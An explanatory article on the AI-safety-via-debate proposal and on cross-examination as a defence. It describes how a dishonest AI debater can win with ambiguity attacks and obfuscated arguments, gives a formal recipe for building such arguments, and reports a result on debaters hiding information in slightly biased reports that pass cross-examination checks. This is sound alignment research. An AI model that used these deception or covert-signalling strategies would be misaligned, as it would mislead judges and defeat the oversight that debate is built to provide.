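# Cross-examination and other early fixes for obfuscated arguments in AI debate

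## The debate game and two ways a false argument can win

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, defend competing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge picks a winner, which training then rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. It depends on what they call its central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They acknowledge that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

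Debate is meant to fix a bad incentive. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described it in *Writeup*, their February 2020 progress report on the previous six months of OpenAI's debate experiments. They compared the problem to hiring a physicist and paying her according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. An AI system that is better at physics than the people grading it has the same incentive. Debate is like hiring a second, equally skilled physicist whose pay depends on exposing flaws in the first one's answers.

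In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of objection and reply until neither expects to change the judge's mind again, without listing the beaches, temperatures and flight prices.

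A single debate transcript is weak evidence on its own. Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers on the OpenAI work, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in April 2021 that a win counts as evidence for an answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. Debate is useful as a training signal. A model that plays many such games against a copy of itself should learn to open with answers it can defend, and then the debate no longer needs to be run. In training, neither side is told to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Researchers assign the roles of honest debater (which defends the better answer truthfully) and dishonest debater (which defends a worse answer by any means the rules allow) to get a clean test. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one, then honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play the game perfectly would be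 honest.

### Argument trees and recursion

Every answer rests on an argument tree. The answer is the claim at the top, supported by subclaims, which are supported by further subclaims, down to leaves small enough for the judge to assess directly. The whole tree may be far too big for anyone to read, so the debate is recursive. In each round, the debaters choose one disputed subclaim, which becomes the whole subject of the next round, until they reach a leaf. The judge's ruling on that leaf decides the debate.

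Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until a single number remains. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds, because each round halves the range. The judge has to add and subtract and check whether one number is prime, but never has to count the primes.

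*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI system submits a large change to a software project and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes the step that calls an external library, denying that the library behaves as claimed. The first system cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A human judge can then look up the version without having understood the rest of the code.

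A ruling on one leaf gives the judge evidence about the unopened leaves because the opponent chose the path to it. In a conjunctive argument, which fails if any step is false, a false claim always has a false subclaim beneath it, and so on down to a false leaf. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call this way of combining subclaims a classic debate strategy in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An opponent who can tell which branch is false at every split will reach a false leaf in as many rounds as the tree has levels. If every leaf is true, the opponent loses whichever path it takes. So when an able opponent has done its best and still reaches a sound leaf, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree. This was the original hope for debate. As Barnes described it to Filan, one debater has the tree in its head and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf.

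The inference holds only if the opponent can find the flaw. If the opponent chooses branches at random in a tree with a million leaves, one of them false, the debate ends on the false leaf about once in a million times, so a sound leaf gives the judge almost no evidence that the whole argument is sound. The 2018 theory met this condition by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Nobody at OpenAI expected to build such debaters. *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano on 23 December 2020, explains that the team had hoped bounded debaters, those with limited computing power, would have clever enough internal representations to unpack the decisive parts of a huge argument for the judge. By then they thought this hope overly optimistic.

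### Rules against simpler evasions

OpenAI's early debates, in which people wrote free text to each other, had more mundane problems. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with another question. By December 2020 the rules contained several countermeasures. In structured rounds, both debaters stated a set of claims and objected to each other's. One claim and an objection to it then became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Every round also included a meta-question about which answer was better given everything both sides had just stated. An honest debater could make it the subject of the next round when the opponent's claims were each correct but misleading together. Recursion payments deducted a small part of a debater's score when it chose where to go next. A debater heading toward a real flaw wins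 those points back at the end, while one playing for time does not.

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to steer towards the flaw in a false argument, and two further attacks undermine that ability. In an ambiguity attack, the honest debater sees the flaw, but when it points the flaw out, its opponent reinterprets the ambiguous wording so that the flaw seems to lie elsewhere. An obfuscated argument has a fixed flaw that neither debater can find.

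### The ambiguity attack

The dishonest debater wants to establish some false conclusion Y. Barnes and colleagues write its argument in this form:

(1) X is true.
(2) X implies Y.
Therefore Y.

X can reasonably be read as X1, which is true but does not imply Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges step (1), the dishonest debater says it meant X1, which is true. If the honest debater challenges step (2), the dishonest debater says it meant X2, which does imply Y. Each defence is correct by itself, but no single reading makes both steps correct.

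Their write-up gives a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this, it claims that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, that claim is true, but the total counts 5 twice, because 5 is also one of the primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the interval contains only one prime. A debater that can wait to define "between" will include 5 when the opponent disputes the count and exclude it when the opponent disputes the addition.

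This is the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. It is worse in a recursive debate than in conversation because once the debaters settle on one step, the other drops out of the discussion. The judge, who should base the ruling on the last round, then sees only a respectable defence of whatever that round is about.

If a term has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. The problem arises when a concept takes more text to define than the judge can read. Under OpenAI's rules of early 2020, each side had 250 characters for a round's argument. If that is too little to fix the meaning of X, at least two readings remain, and the dishonest debater can choose between them after seeing which step the honest debater is challenging. The judge cannot simply rule against vague language, because the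 honest debater has the same limit and will sometimes be vague too. The attack depends on the definition coming after the challenge. OpenAI's remedy is to put the question to a copy of the debater saved before the challenge, which answers without having seen it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The other attack needs no double meanings. Every statement in it can be perfectly precise.

Barnes and colleagues had already described an early form of this problem in February 2020 as the "long computation problem", and one of their examples uses the 2018 counting game to show how debate can fail. Suppose both debaters can count exactly only within short intervals. For longer ones they have a rule of thumb that is right on average but noisy, although they happen to know the exact total for the one long range in dispute. The dishonest debater adds 100 to that total. When it has to split the range, it takes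 the rule-of-thumb figures for the two halves and shifts both by the same amount until they add up to the false total, which leaves each half about 50 too high. The honest debater has only the same rule of thumb, so it can't tell which half to attack and picks one at random. At the next split the excess falls to about 25, then to about 12. By the time the interval is short enough to count exactly, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct. If reaching that point takes 20 halvings, there are about a million short intervals with 100 errors scattered among them, so the honest debater has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on a wrong count.

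The December write-up by Barnes and Christiano gave the problem its present name and a definition. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The tree is so large that no straightforward search of it is likely to hit one of those steps.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the best the honest debater can say about any particular step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

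All three conditions matter. If flaws were common, a random path through the tree would soon reach one. If the tree were small, the judge could have all of it checked. If the honest debater knew where the flaw was, recursion would work as intended.

Later accounts tend to narrow the first condition to a single false subclaim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does this and concludes that the opponent can do no better than guess at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the debaters' ignorance in computational terms, so that working out which answer is wrong is intractable for both of them. The two versions are nearly equivalent for debaters with limited computing power, who are ignorant of much that unlimited computing power would reveal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate protocol can fail.

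### A construction in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument for any false claim F. The construction uses "implies" in the logician's sense, in which "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

The dishonest debater picks some proposition A that, as far as either debater can tell, is about 50% likely to be true. It then makes two claims:

(1) A
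(2) A implies F

Together they yield F. Since F is false, claim (2) is true exactly when A is false. So one of the two claims is false and the other true, and neither debater knows which is which. To defend (1), the dishonest debater picks another uncertain proposition, B, and claims:

(1.1) B implies A
(1.2) (B implies A) implies A

To defend (2) it picks an uncertain proposition C and claims:

(2.1) C implies (A implies F)
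(2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Again, each pair implies the claim above it. If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. The claim "A implies F" is false, and C determines which of the two claims below it is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, while (2.2) is true because its premise is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, because its premise is true and its conclusion false. If A is false, the same reasoning applies to the other side of the tree, with B in place of C.

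| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Exactly one leaf is false in every case. If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one.

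The pattern continues to any depth. To defend a claim P, a debater picks an uncertain Q and asserts "Q implies P" and "(Q implies P) implies P". Both are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. The simpler pair "Q" and "Q implies P" would also support P, but a false Q would put a false leaf under a true claim, and the flaws would multiply and become easier to find. With the first pair, the number of false leaves stays at one while the total number of leaves doubles at every level. At depth 10, the tree has 1,024 leaves, and 1,023 of them are true.

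An honest debater who has to guess at each split therefore reaches the false leaf in about 0.1% of debates. One wrong choice loses the debate, because everything beneath a true claim in this tree is true, and the dishonest debater is then defending the truth. The dishonest debater needs only ten uncertain propositions, one for each split on the single path that recursion follows, whereas writing out the whole tree would take 1,023. The attack works only if the honest debater cannot settle these propositions, since an opponent who knew whether A was true would know which branch to take.

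### The recipe in ordinary language

People don't normally argue in nested implications, so Barnes and Christiano give an informal version of the strategy. A debater who has to defend an answer, true or not, finds a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The formal claim "B implies A" fits this pattern because it is certain to be true if A is true and 50% likely to be true if A is false. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that granting it, even wrongly, gives the answer real support. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Whichever of these two claims is challenged becomes the new answer to defend, and the process repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or is allowed to assume so many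 substantial false claims that defending another one is easy.

Suppose two engineers know that a bridge design is too weak because a scale model collapsed, but the collapse did not show which part gave way. One of them has to argue that the bridge will hold. She claims that the main girders will bear the load, and that if they do, the bridge will hold. The first claim is certainly true if the bridge is sound, and perhaps has an even chance of being true if it is not. Her opponent knows that one of the two claims is wrong, but not which. If he challenges the claim about the girders, she splits it into a claim about each span, and he has to guess again. An honest engineer would make the same claims about a sound bridge.

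The formal version proves that such trees exist. In 2020 there was little empirical evidence on whether debaters could reliably produce persuasive ones in ordinary language. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments about physics problems and, after reviewing them, thought a practised debater could get good at making them. She added that they had not robustly shown this by experiment and that others need not take it as established.

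## Cross-examining saved copies of a debater

Cross-examination counters the ambiguity attack by putting questions about a statement to a copy of the debater saved when it made that statement.

Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down, at the start, every claim they might later need, and then to use only those claims. She gave this up because the tree of possible moves was too large to write down, and an opponent could always look for a question that the list did not cover. She recalled that Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. This saved copy's answers replace the list, and the opponent collects only the ones it needs.

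### The February 2020 rule

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020, a debater normally supports its position in each round with two to four short claims. It may cross-examine instead:

1. The questioner picks any earlier claim or objection, or an answer from an earlier cross-examination.
2. It writes a question about that text, of at most 200 characters.
3. The question goes to a copy of the debater that wrote the text, in the state it was in directly after writing it. The copy remembers everything up to that moment and nothing after it.
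4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The questioner may ask the same question a moderate number of times (the rules suggest ten) and pick which answer to show the judge.
6. The question and the chosen answer enter the transcript of the round in place of an argument, with a note of who answered.

The copies cannot communicate, so none of them can adjust its answers to match another's. The judge sees only the exchanges that a debater quotes. All other questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time, so a debater can ask about several terms before deciding which step to attack. A debater can also question the answers themselves and follow up on vague ones.

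The rule also gives a working definition of meaning. As Barnes explained it, a debater's statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. The same applies to questions debaters write during the debate. The opening question is harder to interpret because a person wrote it. In the discussion below the write-up, a team member proposed interpreting it the way that person would clarify it, but was unsure whether the clarification could draw on things the person did not know when asking.

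### Why neither kind of answer helps a dishonest debater

In the earlier argument from X to Y, X is true on one reading but implies Y only on another. The honest debater asks a saved copy of its opponent which reading it meant. The copy can't tell whether the debate is about the truth of X or about whether X implies Y, so it doesn't know which reading would help its case.

If the copies consistently choose the true reading, the honest debater attacks the inference to Y. If they consistently choose the reading that implies Y, it attacks the claim that X is true. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge their contradictory answers to the same question.

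Repeated questioning makes the last option risky. A copy that picks between two answers at random will give both at least once in ten tries about 99.8% of the time. Even if it gives the less common answer only one time in ten, both will appear about 65% of the time. Repeated questioning can also hurt an honest debater. If it misreads a question once in a hundred replies, it has nearly a 10% chance of giving at least one bad answer in ten tries, which its opponent can then quote.

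Showing a contradiction settles the debate because the judge is told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. Given good evidence that one debater has misled, the judge can decide against it without weighing two long arguments. In training, the assumption will often be false. Barnes and colleagues answer that only the incentive matters. If honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is honest, however badly the judge handles debates between two liars. They were less sure that a model could learn the strategy this way, since a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest model no reward for lying a little less. One reader thought such a reward might exist anyway, because the debater that lies more often will tend to get caught first, but added that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant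 points.

The dilemma also requires the honest debater to know its opponent well. It can ask about one term, but in a large argument it has to deal with many ambiguous terms without asking about all of them. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows, including how often the other would give each answer. A reader objected that copies can differ in what they have worked out, since two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters should share activations (the intermediate results of the model's computation) as well as weights, for example by giving one model two output heads or consulting a single head twice. Barnes relied on the same arrangement when she described the rule to Filan. Two separately trained models would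 not meet this demanding condition.

Where the condition holds, the rule has other uses. Debaters can question each other early to build a pool of claims that both accept, which the judge can then take as true. A debater can also make its opponent take a position on a question the opponent would rather avoid.

### Primes "between" 5 and 10

In the write-up's sample debate, the dishonest debater first claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. They next debate the number of primes up to 10, which the dishonest debater says is five and the honest debater says is four. The dishonest debater gets five by adding two primes "between 5 and 10" to the three up to 5.

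Before objecting, the honest debater asks a saved copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition the addition is sound, so the count of two must be wrong. The honest debater objects to the count, and the final round is about whether that range contains one prime or two, which the judge can check by looking at five numbers.

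If the copy had included 5 in the range, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead. Either way, the honest debater learns the definition before choosing its objection. If the dishonest debater later tries to change the definition, the honest debater can show the judge the earlier exchange.

### The iceberg's displacement

Primes are easy to define, but the problem became serious in the team's physics debates. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower once the air escapes, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows.

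A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces almost the same amount after the air has gone, and the water stays in the tub. But the bubble had helped hold the ice up, and without it more of the ice lies below the waterline. So "the iceberg's displacement" increases if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and stays the same if it means the ice and the air. The dishonest debater needs the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases and the second to defend the inference that the water spills over.

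Barnes and colleagues list further ambiguities in the same phrase. "Displacement due to" the ice could mean the space the submerged ice takes up, or the larger volume of water its weight pushes aside. "Weight" could reasonably mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which differ slightly because the surrounding air also buoys the iceberg up. Any of these distinctions could decide whether a sentence about displacement is correct.

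Without cross-examination, the honest debater could try to explain that its opponent had used the phrase in one sense in the top-level argument and was now defending it in another. This explanation took up much of the character limit, required the judge to keep two rounds in mind, and did not work reliably. The team expected it to work less well with concepts less familiar than volume.

With cross-examination, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. It asks several times and acts on the most common answer, so it always has at least one example of that answer to quote.

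If the usual answer is "only the ice", the claim that displacement increases is true, but the conclusion no longer follows, because water spills over only if the total displacement increases. The honest debater then quotes the answer and disputes the inference.

If the usual answer is "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower by pointing out that the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.

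The copy may also refuse to answer or say that neither description is right. The honest debater then has to rephrase the question to address the complaint and try again. If the copies keep dodging, the honest debater can quote a reply to show the judge that its opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues say they only hope this will work, whereas they think the honest debater should win reliably if the copy picks one of the descriptions. The difference matters because the rule doesn't stop a debater from evading every time.

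### Questioning a language model

Unlike a person, a language model can be copied as it was at a chosen moment in a debate. Its memory of the debate is the text it reads before each reply, so deleting the later text restores its earlier state. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives two ways to do this: run several copies of the same model or, more efficiently, query one model with the earlier messages of the debate removed.

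*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a debate between two debaters, Alice and Bob. On his second turn, Bob questions a saved copy of Alice from her first turn, and the human judge can see her answers. The same proposal adds transparency tools, which would let a debater inspect the internal workings of its opponent's earlier versions as well as question them.

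These accounts differ in how much of the debate they delete. The 2020 rule keeps everything up to the disputed statement, so the copy can say what it meant by "the iceberg" in a particular sentence. A model with the whole debate removed can report what it believes, but it can explain the sentence only if the questioner supplies it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version of the second kind, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate, asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and brings the answer back into the main debate. A true-or-false question leaves less room for evasion than an open one, but the questioner has to work out which proposition to ask about.

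*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also widens the rule for its mathematical results. Both the judge and the debaters may question independent copies of either side, and the judge need not read the whole transcript. Cross-examination expands the set of problems that debate can decide from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP, which is believed to be much larger.

### Two substitutes for human debaters

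OpenAI was testing its rules on people, so it needed games that gave people the same incentives without copying anyone.

In good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question may rewind the debate. Suppose that in round 5 Alice asks Bob about something he said in round 2, and his answer surprises her. They go back to round 2, Bob confirms how he will answer that question, and they replay the debate from there. Alice can make different moves now that she knows his answer. When a debate runs to the end without a rewind, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as if both had committed to their answers at the start.

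The weakness is that a losing debater could rewind forever. The game could take exponentially long, and it finishes quickly only if both players respect its purpose and talk openly about what they mean, so that each knows almost everything the other knows. Barnes and colleagues thought it acceptable to rely on good faith because the human game only stands in for a machine version, in which the copies themselves would give debaters the incentive to play this way. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were telling debaters to discuss in advance, as fully as possible, how they would answer.

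The other substitute uses teams of two and needs less trust. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside the room. Both debaters may write as many notes as they like about what they mean. The opponent can read the notes but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to the later debate, she challenges it:

1. Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the statement in question, and answers Alice's question.
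2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers, without knowing who gave which.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

If Bob has shifted his meaning, his answer should suit the current argument suspiciously well while his partner's should not, so Alice's partner has a good chance of telling the two answers apart. Bob can protect himself by writing clear notes early and sticking to them. The team had not tested this game when it published the rules.

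### Objections to the team game

The write-up appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss such proposals, and readers soon found ways to exploit the team game.

One reader objected that a team could benefit from challenging without any real suspicion. Alice's partner can guess blindly and be right half the time, so a team that puts its chance of persuading the judge below 50% should challenge at once, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. Another reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge must have almost no chance of winning.

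The reader who first raised the problem also pointed out that a challenge passes information between teammates. To make the guess, Alice's partner reads the whole debate, while Bob's partner sees only the early part. If Alice has made a mistake, she can issue a challenge just so that her partner reads what happened and avoids repeating it. This matters if the debate continues after the challenge, for instance because the two answers were identical and the organisers cancelled the challenge. Limiting each game to one challenge would let a dishonest team use it up early to deny it to the honest team.

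Another proposal was to drop the guess. Alice asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, Bob and his partner answer separately, and Alice wins outright if they disagree. The reader who suggested this also noticed that Alice could exploit it by asking something abstruse and remote from the debate, such as whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two honest teammates may well answer such a question differently, and they would then lose the debate.

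A further reply noted that Bob and his partner could agree to say "yes" to everything. Flipping some questions at random would stop this, provided the players could not recognise a flipped question. One teammate might hear "is it a dog?" and the other "is it not a dog?" Alice could also phrase her question so that "yes" helps her own argument. But yes-or-no answers lose an advantage of the guessing game, where a human partner can see that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing in one debate and differ in a way that matters in another.

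Another reader worried that Bob's partner might foresee where the debate was heading and give an answer that matched Bob's. This reader preferred to leave partners out and let Alice question Bob directly as soon as she suspected an ambiguity. That could take longer, because Alice might have to abandon one line of attack and start another, but it would not depend on keeping a partner ignorant.

The version in Barnes and Christiano's December update is simpler. When Alice asks about an earlier statement, Bob's partner reads the debate up to that statement and answers in Bob's place. Alice's partner does not read the debate. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, so there is no 50% gamble. Abstruse questions can still cause trouble because the partner's answer may differ from what Bob honestly meant, but this leaves Bob with an awkward quotation rather than an automatic defeat. The method still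 fails if the partner can predict the rest of the debate. Using saved copies of a model fails in a similar way if the copies can predict which step the questioner plans to attack.

### Evasion, draws and a game without an equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues thought that if a dishonest strategy did break cross-examination, it would probably mix evasion with inconsistency. A debater might avoid saying anything definite enough to expose a flawed step or contradict what it says later. They argued that it must still make definite claims at some point to support its conclusion. Suppose the opponent asks a saved copy whether claim C is true, and the copy replies that the question is badly framed. The debater should then be unable to rely on C later, because the opponent can quote that reply. They call their general argument for this "hand-wavy", and it depends heavily on the judge. Some questions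 are badly framed, and an honest debater has to be able to say so, so the judge must distinguish fair complaints from evasion on a subject the judge does not understand.

Barnes told Filan that the team feared forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is useless. A dishonest debater that cannot win may still delay and confuse matters until the judge can't decide, and cross-examination might give it new ways to do this, such as answering each question with a request for clarification. The team planned to look for strategies that exploit the rule, then change the rule to remove them.

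The game may also have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by switching. A dishonest debater does better if the honest debater can't predict its answers and so attacks the wrong step. It also does better if its saved copies all give the same answer, so that there is no contradiction to quote. But because the honest debater is another copy of the same model, the dishonest debater's answers have to be unpredictable to one copy of itself and consistent across the others.

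Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can coordinate in secret. If one team settles on rock, the other team knows and plays paper. The first team would then do better with scissors, the second with rock, and so on. In the ordinary game, players avoid this cycle by choosing at random. Here, teammates who each choose at random with equal odds make different moves two-thirds of the time and lose. Any random choice risks a mismatch, so a team always does better with whichever single move is best against its opponents. But no pair of single moves is stable either.

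This reasoning treats each team as one player that can change both its moves together. If only one person could change at a time, it would be stable for all four to choose at random, although both teams would usually lose through mismatches. A model trained against itself is closer to a team, because one update changes every copy. The researchers said only that they thought the formal game had no equilibrium and that training might produce strange or unstable behaviour. Training can still go well in a game without an equilibrium, but nobody can argue that it will settle on honest play on the grounds that honest play is the equilibrium.

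### Accurate reports that carry other information

These doubts all concern a debater that tries to win with a false claim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater whose claim may be true. They prove that it can pass the accuracy checks of a cross-examination protocol and still use its reports to convey information unrelated to the question. In their example, a debater argues that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody has asked the judge to decide the cause.

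The proof uses a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The debate is about a long computation with random steps, some of which stand for human judgements. The first debater claims that the computation ends in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. At each step, it reports the probability that the next bit is a 1. Independent copies of both debaters then supply random numbers, and their combined value decides the bit, so neither side can control the result. The second debater, the cross-examiner, estimates the probability itself and can stop the debate if the report looks wrong. The judge then tests only the disputed step.

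Estimates from random samples are never exact, so the checks have to allow small errors. The cross-examiner objects if its estimate differs from the report by 1/(2d) or more, where d is larger when errors in single steps have more effect on the final result. In the least sensitive case that the theorems cover, d is 150 and this threshold is a third of a percentage point.

Suppose the first debater wants to reveal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. It adds a small amount Δ to every reported probability if the answer is yes, and subtracts Δ if it is no. If Δ is below 1/(16d), or about 0.04 percentage points when d is 150, an honest cross-examiner will almost never object. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true chance of ending in "yes". The change biases each bit in the transcript very slightly, and with enough bits a reader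 can detect the direction of the bias and therefore the answer.

Holland and colleagues measure the leak by conditional mutual information. This is the number of bits of information the judge's view of the debate gives about the hidden answer, beyond what the debated question already reveals. Zero means the debate adds nothing about the answer, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand.

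They illustrate the idea with a program that searches a list for any marked entry. One half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other, but which half is hidden. The program checks random entries until it finds a marked one. Its answer is always correct, and the search takes equally long on average whichever half has more marked entries. But the answer comes from the half with more marked entries three times out of four. If both arrangements were equally likely at first, one answer gives about 0.19 bits of information about which half that is. A program that deliberately searched one half more often could send a message of its own this way.

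In the debate, the guaranteed leak grows in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the bias and T is the number of steps, until it levels off at a fixed share of the original uncertainty. When d is 150 and Δ is at the upper limit of the safe range, Δ²T reaches 1 after roughly 5.8 million steps. That is a slow leak, but the protocol is meant for computations too long for a judge to follow. The proof assumes that the hidden answer is uncertain and that each step's probability lies between 1% and 99%, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for bias. If the bias exceeds the safe range, the cross-examiner will object and the debater will lose. Even then, the judge sees the disputed report, and that single number can reveal the hidden answer.

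To limit the leak, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. It can object if the reports in a sliding window of the last W steps have drifted in one direction. The judge then re-estimates every step in the window, averages the signed differences from the reports, and rules against the debater if the average is at least 1/(4d√W). Chance errors largely cancel over many steps while a constant bias does not, so the judge can detect a smaller bias with a longer window. When the disputed claim is true and the bias is at least 1/(d√W), the biased debater wins at most 1 time in 150. An unbiased debater still wins at least 3 times in 5.

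Only the judge has to do extra sampling for this. Catching a bias of 1/(16d), the size at which the single-step guarantee stops holding, takes a window of 256 steps. By the paper's formulas, that requires about 560 times as many samples as a ruling on a single step. Catching a bias half as large takes a window four times as long.

Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the strategy they study, in which the bias always points the same way. A debater could instead signal "yes" by adding Δ on odd steps and subtracting it on even steps, and signal "no" by doing the reverse. The differences would cancel within the window, but anyone who knew the schedule could still read the answer.

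## What cross-examination adds in theory, and why obfuscated arguments survive it

Cross-examination also had theoretical support. Barnes and colleagues proved that saved copies greatly enlarge the range of questions a debate can settle. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and requires them to carry out a step that bounded debaters cannot.

### Four sizes of argument

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving or checking them grows with n, the length of the question. Theorists treat polynomial growth, such as n³, as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as unmanageable. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

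In the results on debate, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time stands in for the human judge. Four complexity classes then correspond to four sizes of argument that such a judge might come to trust:

- NP covers claims with a proof short enough for the judge to read from start to finish, such as a completed sudoku grid.
- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, also requires a short written proof, but the judge may check it with random tests. Some proof of a true claim must pass more than two-thirds of the time, and no proof of a false claim may pass as often as one-third of the time.
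- PSPACE covers problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The full argument may have exponentially many steps, but everything that one step passes on to the next is short enough for the judge to read.
- NEXP covers claims with an exponentially long proof that a computer could check step by step in exponential time. What one step passes on to the next may itself be exponentially long.

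Each class contains the ones before it.

### How debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues show that adding turns extends the problems a debate can settle from NP to PSPACE. If one debater, Alice, makes a statement and the judge checks it, the judge can settle problems in NP. If Bob can reply, Alice wins when she has a statement to which he has no good reply, and this covers problems that seem to be outside NP. Further turns add more layers of the same condition, that Alice has a move that works whatever Bob replies. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

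The question of whether the first player can win a game of Go with a limited number of turns has this form. Two perfect players can answer it by playing one game in front of a judge who knows only the rules and how to count the score.

Simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps is also in PSPACE, if the state of the process at any moment has a short description. Alice states how the process ends and what it looks like halfway, and the debate then proceeds like the prime-counting game, with about n rounds for 2ⁿ steps. The method works only for processes without randomness. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theory leads them to hope that the models' ability, rather than the judge's, would limit what debate can do.

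Under the 2018 rules, debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. The judge reads the whole transcript, so the transcript must be short. A computer with enough memory for one transcript can find the winner by trying every possible debate, reusing the same memory each time. Barnes and colleagues thought this limit was one source of their trouble with ambiguity.

### A machine whose state is too large to describe

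Their formal example uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes its memory one small step at a time according to fixed rules. Its state is the complete contents of its memory and its current position. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and the dishonest debater falsely claims that it finishes in state C. To support this, the debater says that the machine starts in state A and is in state B at the halfway point.

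If the states are short, this is the same as the simulation game. Since A does not lead to C, either A does not lead to B or B does not lead to C, and the honest debater attacks whichever half is wrong.

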